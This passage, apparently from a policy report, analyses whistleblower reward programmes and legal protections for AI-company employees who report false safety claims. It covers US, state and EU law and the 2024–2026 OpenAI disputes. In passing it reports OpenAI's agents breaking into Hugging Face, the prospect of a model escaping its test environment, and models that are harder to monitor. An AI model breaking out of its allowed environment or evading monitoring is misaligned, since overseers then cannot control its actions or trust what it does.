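*The Incentives Matrix*, a 2010 study by Feldman and Lobel, further supports the idea of crowding out. They described misconduct to more than 2,000 employees and asked what they would do under different legal rules. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive. When they were less troubled by it, money mattered more. People's answers about an imagined case may not match what they would do at work. The laboratory experiment measured real choices, but its participants weren't risking their careers.

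The results may differ partly because the studies asked about different kinds of wrongdoing. An engineer who believes her company is about to release something deadly probably does not need a payment to report it, and might resent the offer. An evaluator who thinks the system card is inaccurate, but that three days of testing were probably enough, has a weaker moral reason to report. Feldman and Lobel's findings suggest that a reward would do more to motivate the evaluator.

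The increase in qui tam suits after the three court rulings suggests that larger rewards attract more suits than they deter through crowding out. But relators in those regions could already earn a great deal, so people who disliked the idea of payment had probably been put off before the rulings. Introducing rewards for AI employees for the first time could have a different effect, and none of these studies tested people who had joined a company because they cared about AI safety.

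### Would employees go straight to the government?

Employers often argue that rewards undermine internal complaint systems. A manager who hears about a shortened evaluation on the day it stops could order the team to finish it, while an agency might take years to act on the same report. If a reward persuades employees to bypass the manager, it could delay the correction.

In Iwasaki's (2025) model, internal reporting first becomes more likely as outside rewards grow, then less likely, and eventually stops. The initial rise may occur because a company with more to fear from an outside report has more reason to treat internal ones well. Once the reward is large enough, no reasonable treatment by the company can outweigh it. The best reward in the model balances prevention through internal reports against deterrence through external ones.

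The court rulings give some evidence about real employees. Dey and colleagues examined 1,335 suits by employees and found no significant change in the share in which the employee had first complained internally. Their 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a large fall among these suits. But an employee who complains internally and gets the problem fixed usually does not sue, so the study would have missed it if larger rewards had made such successful complaints less common.

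It is also unclear how much employers would lose. Of the 1,666 employees behind these suits, 897 had first given their employer a chance to act by reporting internally, although no law required it. Most of them went to their supervisor or to top management, and only 2–4% used a hotline. They said their companies ignored about 60% of their complaints, tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases and investigated only 6%. These are the employees' own accounts, and companies that responded well are less likely to appear in a sample of lawsuits.

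About 30% of the suits that employees took straight to the authorities settled, compared with 25% of those in which the relator had complained internally, so the suits that bypassed the company were not obviously worse. Relators who explained why they had bypassed the company most often cited fear of retaliation.

A related worry is that an informant might wait for the wrongdoing to grow, because a larger penalty would bring a larger reward. An experiment by Scheetz and Wall offers some support for this. They asked office workers and managers how they would respond to frauds above and below the SEC's $1 million threshold, and awareness of the Dodd-Frank rewards appeared to make people more inclined to delay. In later interviews, people were confused about whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or the sanction, even after reading the rule. Some may therefore have planned to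 wait for a fraud to reach $1 million when waiting would not have helped them.

The SEC's reductions for delay and the first-to-file rule for qui tam suits both discourage waiting. In the four-week example, all three evaluators saw the test stop, so any one who waited for the company to repeat the false claim to more customers would run a considerable risk that another would file first. The pressure to report early would be much weaker if only one person knew.

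### Too many tips, and lawyers who choose among them

An agency has to read false and trivial reports before it can discard them, and a few people can easily add to that work. Two people sent the SEC thousands of tips a year. Longer investigations, like the Justice Department's after the court rulings, also leave an agency with a fixed staff less time for its other work, even if they are worth it.

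Lawyers screen out some weak cases before the government sees them. Most relators cannot pay for years of litigation, so their lawyers typically work for a share of the recovery and go unpaid if the case fails. Leder-Luis treats suing as a decision that both the relator and the lawyer must accept. A lawyer who expects to lose should refuse. This screening is weaker in the SEC programme, where anyone can send a tip without a lawyer and loses almost nothing if it fails.

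Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) acknowledges the wide praise for the SEC and CFTC programmes but argues that the agencies have in effect left much of the selection of tips to private lawyers, with little public supervision. Platt is also concerned that some of these lawyers benefit from their connections to the agencies, often as former officials. Informants without such a lawyer may be less likely to get attention, even if their information is just as good.

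Lawyers who once worked at the SEC may do well because they know what its staff need, or because the staff trust them too much, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each reason contributes. Either way, lawyers who are paid a share of the penalty will tend to choose cases by how much money they are likely to bring in. A tip about a skipped evaluation that harmed nobody might be important to an AI regulator but worth little to a law firm. Relying on lawyers to sort reports could therefore filter out the cases that a programme for safety claims most needs.

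### Why an agency should not act on every report

Responding to as many good reports as possible, which the argument so far has assumed an agency wants to do, can backfire. Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019) show why in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, using a model with three parties: someone who may misbehave, an informant who can see what they do, and an authority that must decide whether to intervene. The authority cannot verify the informant's message, and the accused can threaten to punish the informant if the authority intervenes.

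Suppose a regulator investigates a company whenever an evaluator reports it, and never otherwise. The company's managers can then threaten to punish the evaluator if investigators arrive. The evaluator knows that reporting will certainly lead to punishment and that staying silent will avoid it, so if the punishment is bad enough, the evaluator won't report. The regulator's promise to act on every report has made the threat more effective.

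Now suppose the regulator investigates 60% of the companies that someone reports and 30% of the rest. Reporting raises the chance of an investigation, and therefore of punishment, by 30 percentage points instead of 100. Silence no longer keeps the evaluator safe. The threat also becomes more expensive for the managers, because they may have to carry it out against an employee who said nothing. If one company in ten has an informant, only about 18% of the investigations would follow a report, so the managers would usually be wrong to blame an informant. (Of 1,000 companies, 60 would face an investigation after a report and 270 without one.)

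This protection has a downside, because the regulator ignores 40% of the reports it receives and spends time on companies that nobody has accused. It can respond to most reports when companies' retaliation against informants is mild, but it may learn more by being somewhat less responsive when retaliation is severe.

A small number of complaints is also hard to interpret, because companies may be behaving well or may have frightened everyone into silence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still learn from reports it cannot verify if it accounts for how its own policy affects them. For instance, it could respond more readily to reports in some places than in others and compare how the number of reports changes.

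Their model is less relevant once an informant has provided a run log or a message from an executive, because the agency can check these. It matters most at the start, when the agency has only someone's word and must decide whether to act visibly. Rewards also complicate the advice, because an informant whose report the agency deliberately ignores earns nothing, so the agency might need to offer a larger reward to make reporting equally attractive. And if only three evaluators saw the test stop, an investigator who asked about that test would cast suspicion on all three, even if the agency had visited many other companies.

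Severe penalties can cause a different problem. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who could harm several people, each of whom knows only about their own case. If the punishment is very large compared with the benefit of the crime, an offender who has harmed one person has more reason to leave the others alone. People then base their decision to accuse partly on whether they expect others to accuse, and their reports can become almost useless as evidence. Smaller punishments can make the reports more informative. The result does not transfer easily to the four-week example, where all nine employees know about the same event and their accounts should agree. It is more relevant to separate complaints about a manager who pressured evaluators one at a time.

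### Why British regulators rejected rewards

After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission asked the UK's financial regulators to look into American-style rewards. In July 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority advised against them. They had spoken to American agencies and found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also thought a programme would be expensive to run, would pay only a few whistleblowers and do nothing for the rest, and might encourage malicious reports and weaken companies' internal systems.

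Some of what the regulators concluded was reasonable given the evidence they had. The SEC programme was then only three years old, and by 2016 it had paid only 34 people, according to Call and colleagues. The health-care comparison had already been published, but the studies of the court rulings, Medicare spending and accounting fraud all came later. But the regulators treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to try rewards, while American officials pointed to the cases that the same programme was helping them to bring.

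British policy has since moved towards rewards. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In 2024 the director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, publicly argued for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, introduced a scheme close to the American model, which pays informants 15–30% of the extra tax it collects in large cases. For *The Inside Track*, a study of rewards and economic crime, Lockhart (2024) interviewed officials, lawyers and academics in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. A related briefing note, *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025), describes rewards mainly as a way to help regulators detect and deter crime.

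This is a different standard from the one the regulators emphasised in 2014. A programme that pays a few dozen people and disappoints thousands looks like a failure if its purpose is to treat whistleblowers fairly, but it may look like a success if its purpose is to catch offenders. The later studies provide much better evidence on whether programmes catch offenders than on whether they treat whistleblowers fairly, so officials who care most about fairness could read all of them and still object.

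Opposition continues in the US as well. Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants*, an opinion article from 2026, raises the possibility that payments distort what people report and what agencies choose to enforce. The evidence does little to support the fear that rewards mainly attract false reports. The concern about enforcement priorities is harder to dismiss, because informants have most to gain from reporting violations that carry large penalties.

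## What do AI employees risk by speaking up, and what law protects them?

An employee who reports a false safety claim may lose their job and unvested shares, and many foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. A reward has to outweigh whatever risk the law doesn't remove. Most of the public evidence from frontier developers concerns OpenAI, perhaps only because more of its former staff have spoken to the press. It doesn't show that OpenAI treats critics worse than its competitors do.

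### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Its exit documents allowed it to cancel the equity of anyone who refused, including vested equity, which the employee had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But an employee who signs for fear of losing $2 million stays quiet even if the company would never have carried out the threat.

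In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. According to LawAI, a think tank, they also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of little use to them because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were still unregulated. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after that had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued debate about the technology.

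A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's severance, non-disclosure and employment agreements were illegal because they could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators, according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). In their letter to the SEC's chair, they also alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. If companies could do this, they could defeat a reward programme by adding a paragraph to their contracts. OpenAI said it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process, and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies.

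Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, then wrote to OpenAI about the agreements. His letter cites a newspaper report that OpenAI's safety team rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet the company's own launch date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The dispute over these tests is probably the closest public case at a frontier developer to the four-week example. The public learned of it through the press, and American law gives employees of private companies very little protection for talking to reporters.

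### Dismissals with two explanations

In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she flatly denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who recount the case, point out that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders also can't rule out retaliation.

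The most disputed case began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams.

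Each of the three has given an account of what happened:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the outside groups examining the Hugging Face attack. He says that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his post).
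- **Balesni** says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of its intellectual property and has invited it to write to him with specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- **Wang** says she accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

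In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers said they had followed the company's working norms and had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. They also denied being the source of a press leak about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations on monitoring and outside evaluators. It also said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that two days before the dismissals,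 OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have a good reason that it cannot explain without exposing confidential information or harming the three researchers further. But its silence makes the accusation hard to rebut, and colleagues who work with outside evaluators cannot tell which conversations might get them fired. An insider who finds only three days of results from a four-week test might well want to ask an outside expert whether the missing tests mattered, but that would seem riskier after October 2026.

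### Three federal laws and the order of reporting

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and three seem most relevant to a false safety claim.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Dodd-Frank Act | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Fraud on shareholders, some other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A violation of securities law | A false claim for federal money |
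| Who must receive it | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, before the retaliation happens | Nobody in particular; an internal complaint can be enough |
| Private companies | Mostly outside the law | Covered | Covered |
| Time limit for a claim | 180 days | Usually six years | Three years |
| Back pay | Single, with interest | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |

Suppose one of the three evaluators in the four-week example works for a private developer. She tells her manager that the system card will mislead investors, and the company fires her a week later. Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect her because her employer is private. Dodd-Frank does not protect her either, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that its protection starts only once a person has reported to the SEC. It might have covered her if she had written to the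 SEC before she spoke to her manager. She could use the False Claims Act only if the false claim had helped the company obtain federal money.

An evaluator who reports a problem internally can still claim an award if they go to the SEC within 120 days, but they have no Dodd-Frank protection until they report to the SEC. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowers often report internally first, so this gap probably affects many people.

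Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, so Sarbanes-Oxley covers their American staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private for nearly all their history. American courts have generally refused to apply the Act to people working abroad, which would leave out most of Google DeepMind's staff in London.

According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors in 2014. Those contractors could in principle include a private AI developer, but some lower courts have read the decision narrowly, so an evaluator would be unwise to depend on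 it.

All three laws require the employee to connect the false claim to investors or federal money. An evaluator who objects only because the public was misled, or because the model may be dangerous, has no claim under any of them.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

Anti-retaliation laws help people who have already spoken up. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies even before that, barring anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

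The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no employee who had failed to report because of the warning. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing employees file complaints but made them give up any whistleblower award. The OpenAI whistleblowers alleged much the same about OpenAI's agreements.

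These are small penalties for a frontier developer, although the SEC has fined some financial firms millions of dollars under the rule. The rule also covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a contract that discouraged an evaluator from writing to California's attorney general about a dangerous model would not break it.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to restrict what their staff say. Training methods are very valuable to competitors. An employee who describes how a company stores a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may help a thief or a foreign intelligence service steal them. The log of a biological-weapons evaluation may contain working answers to dangerous questions. Safety teams also need to discuss half-formed worries without those worries reaching the press. OpenAI made a version of this last argument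 in October 2026, when it said that its work depends on a high degree of trust.

The law is meant to accommodate these interests mainly by limiting who may receive the information, so that a secret can reach investigators without reaching competitors. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people cannot face liability under trade-secret law for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

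How much an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a company's claim that a relator had broken her confidentiality agreement by copying almost 11 gigabytes of its files, because she had taken far more than she could justify. An evaluator who wants to show that a test stopped on the third day needs the run log, the test plan and perhaps a few messages. A careful informant could leave behind the test questions and the model's answers, which would add a lot of danger and little proof.

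This compromise works less well when no law has been broken. The trade-secret exemption covers only suspected violations, so an employee who discloses secret details of a lawful but dangerous project to an official may still face a lawsuit. The exemption also doesn't protect an employee who consults an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the evaluator has signed its own confidentiality agreement with the developer.

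### Dangers that break no law

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government agency beforehand that a model might escape its test environment, because nothing illegal had happened yet.

Since 1989 the Whistleblower Protection Act has protected federal employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. Courts look at how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. They developed this test in the case of a US Park Police chief who lost her job after warning that staff shortages were making parks less safe. Employees can be protected for warning of a danger before it causes harm, but not for reporting a vague fear.

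A false process claim could be hard to fit into this standard. In the four-week example, the harm could be very serious, but nobody knows how likely it is because the company stopped the test that was supposed to measure it. The company could call the danger speculative, and an honest evaluator might have to agree. An employee who had seen a model give working instructions for a weapon would meet the standard much more easily than one who had seen only that most of the test plan never ran.

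Another federal law may already cover some AI employees. It bars federal contractors from retaliating against staff who disclose, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Staff can make the disclosure to an agency, to Congress or to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Gitau and colleagues mention the law as a precedent for protecting people who don't work directly for the organisation they report. Several frontier developers sell their models to federal agencies, so their employees may have more protection than discussions of the gap usually suggest, though it is uncertain how a court would apply the law to dangers that have little to do with the government contract.

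### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at frontier developers. It protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken, as Transparency International U.S. (2025) emphasises. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a high threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticise. The threshold does not apply to employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself, which bans certain false statements about safety. An evaluator who reported the four-week claim might therefore not need to show that anyone was in danger.

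SB 53's special protections, however, cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Among the nine people who know about the shortened test, the three evaluators would clearly qualify, and the security employee and the executives probably would, depending on their duties. It is unclear whether the two training engineers and the policy employee who helped draft the system card would qualify. The special protections do not cover contractors.

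Employees left out can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a supervisor or a government agency. A training engineer who reasonably believed that the four-week claim broke SB 53 could use it. If the company dismissed her within 90 days of her report, the law would presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company showed otherwise.

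Whether SB 53 protects the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October depends partly on whom they warned. If they were covered employees, the law could protect what they told their managers about a catastrophic danger. It would not protect their conversations with METR in the same way, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. A court would first decide whether a protected warning contributed to the dismissals. If it did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. A serious breach of its information rules might be enough to prove that.

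New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It covers current and former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as violations of law. Employees must normally try in good faith to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger and for cases where they expect the company to destroy evidence. Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they name New York as the exception. Since 2025, Illinois has also protected employees who in good faith report this kind of danger to public health or safety. Neither law is likely to help an evaluator who works in San Francisco.

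### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

European law covers more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it could cover an outside evaluator. Once whistleblowers show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Whistleblowers can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger.

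The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces those duties, opened an online channel in November 2025 where insiders can report anonymously and exchange messages with its staff.

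An evaluator in California can report through the AI Office's channel, though the office does not pay informants. The information might be just as useful as a report from someone in Paris, but protecting the evaluator would be much harder, because a European court would have difficulty making an American company reinstate someone in San Francisco. For most frontier AI employees, anonymity is probably more valuable than the directive's legal remedies. It would be weak protection in the four-week example, because the company could soon work out who had the logs.

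### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The 2024 disputes did much to prompt it. LawAI writes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit documents helped convince industry employees and lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal AI technology. It would also protect them if they report an "AI violation", which covers both breaches of federal law connected with AI and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was such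 a vulnerability or violation, and could report it to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would protect an evaluator who told her manager first.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to court. She would have to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. She would have six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the key facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. Employers could not require employees to waive these rights or to take disputes to private arbitration.

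The bill would not clearly protect someone who reported only that a company had ignored its own safety framework. The evaluator in the four-week example would have to argue that the false claim broke a federal law, such as one against fraud, or that the shortened test left a specific danger unaddressed. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends that the bill also cover failures to follow internal safety protocols, and gives the rushed GPT-4o tests as an example. This change would cover the three-day test directly. It might also give companies another reason to write vaguer protocols, but the effect might be small because protecting employees burdens a company less than a fine for breaking its own rules.

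### AIWI's proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues analyzed the bill for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. They support the bill but propose changes in five areas.

The analysis's most important criticism of the bill's wording concerns the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, which the law for federal employees does not require. A company could cite any response, however superficial, as evidence that the employee had no protection. The analysis recommends deleting the phrase, so that reporting the danger would be enough. It also recommends extending the bill to violations of state AI laws, because otherwise an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection.

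Outside evaluators need a different change. A researcher testing a developer's model may notice that the developer has reported the results selectively. But the researcher works for the testing organisation, which may have a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract. The proposed amendment would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would matter more if developers kept their promises to give evaluators the kind of access employees have.

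The bill also does not mention equity. In self-reported data, the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers was about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares, and in one recent California case the court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy without equity might cover only 20–30% of an employee's real loss.

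The size of the shortfall depends on the share price. If an engineer receives half of her $557,000 annual pay in equity, her salary is about $279,000. Double back pay on the salary alone would be $557,000 for each year out of work, which equals her full pay. But if the shares had tripled in value since the company granted them, each lost year would have been worth about $1.1 million, and the award would cover only half. At a fast-growing company, doubling the back pay could easily fail to make up for the missing equity. The analysis also suggests letting a whistleblower's equity vest early as compensation for lost future pay, and compares the resulting incentive to an SEC award.

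Visas are another weakness. An employee on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, so a court victory three years later may come too late. The proposed amendment would treat it as retaliation if a company withdrew sponsorship in response to a report. An employee with a credible case could receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Another amendment would let a court order the company to keep an employee in her job during the dispute.

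Several other proposals aim to discourage retaliation before it happens:

- **Contracts:** a general version of Rule 21F-17 would forbid agreements that discourage any report the bill protects.
- **Timing:** as in California, the law would presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a report was retaliation.
- **Fines:** a company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is $50 million.
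- **Criminal penalties:** managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had disclosed a serious public danger.
- **Going public:** employees could speak to the press if official channels had failed, if they reasonably believed those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Classified information would stay outside this protection.

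Going public conflicts most sharply with the developers' case for confidentiality. A regulator can keep an evaluation log secret, but a newspaper cannot take back what it has printed, and an employee who wrongly believes a danger is imminent could reveal something harmful. The proposal is close to the European rule, but Gitau and colleagues acknowledge it would be new in American law. Congress could pass the amendments on contracts, equity and visas without settling the dispute over public disclosure.

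### The bill's progress and its rivals

The bill has gained support but has not reached a vote. Its backers include 22 whistleblower and AI groups, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate version went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and the House version to the Education and Workforce Committee (Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

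In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

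Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the committee that has held the Senate bill. Sanders is strongly interested in AI risks, so a new version of the bill might move faster. But Democratic leaders are preparing broader AI legislation, and whistleblower protection could become one part of a much larger negotiation.

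One such package, the Great American AI Act, already includes its own whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026 and later split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they put the rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside review. It would also replace much of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers.

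That could weaken protection for employees even if the states' whistleblower laws survived. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would bar state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those duties are separate from rules against retaliation, but protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 depends on SB 53's duties remaining in force. If federal law removed them, an employee would have to show a catastrophic danger or a violation of some other law. Transparency International U.S. warned more broadly that an earlier proposal to override state AI laws would leave companies free to fire employees who raised concerns about dangerous practices.

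Trahan has since revised the bill to let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

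The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not pay informants, as The Legal 500 points out. Even if Congress passed it with every amendment AIWI wants, an evaluator seeking a reward would still have to show that the four-week claim broke securities law, cheated the government or fell under another law that offers rewards.

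## Which false AI safety claims could earn a reward under current law?

Two American reward programmes might pay someone who reports a false safety claim, though Congress designed neither with AI testing in mind. The SEC can act if the claim misled investors, and the False Claims Act applies if it helped the company obtain federal money. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that forbid large AI developers to lie about following their own safety frameworks. These laws fit the four-week claim much more closely, but none of them provides for paying informants.

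### False statements to investors

To win a fraud case over the four-week sentence, the SEC would generally have to show that the sentence was false or misleading, material, and connected with the sale or trading of shares, and that the company knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Unlike shareholders who sue, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the sentence or lost money.

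The connection with shares has become easier to show for some developers. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June, and Alphabet and Meta have long been public companies. OpenAI was still raising money from private investors that autumn.

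The SEC can also bring cases against private developers, because the ban on fraud covers private share sales. In 2018 it charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving its investors. A private AI developer could face a similar case if it gave a false system card to investors in a funding round, or to people buying shares from its staff. But an evaluator may not know what those investors received. Of the nine people who know about the short test, probably only the two executives would also have seen the funding-round documents.

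Whether the SEC could prove a safety claim false depends on how the company worded it. The run logs would disprove the four-week sentence, but breaking a promise about future tests would not be enough to prove the promise false. Opinions are less straightforward. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when selling shares to the public, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. A company that told investors it believed its testing was thorough, without mentioning that it had stopped after three days, might break this rule.

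Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise of this general kind on the day the company listed. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise sets no minimum period and leaves the company to decide when it is confident. If a developer made such a promise and then released a model after three days of testing, an informant would need evidence that its leaders doubted the model's safety at the time or had never meant to keep the promise.

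### What the SolarWinds case settled

The closest precedent for a false claim about safety procedures is the cybersecurity case against SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 attackers, widely believed to be Russian intelligence officers, hid malicious code in an update to one of its products. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about how well SolarWinds protected itself. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website. Like a safety framework, it described internal practices that outsiders could not easily check, including rules on passwords and who could use which systems.

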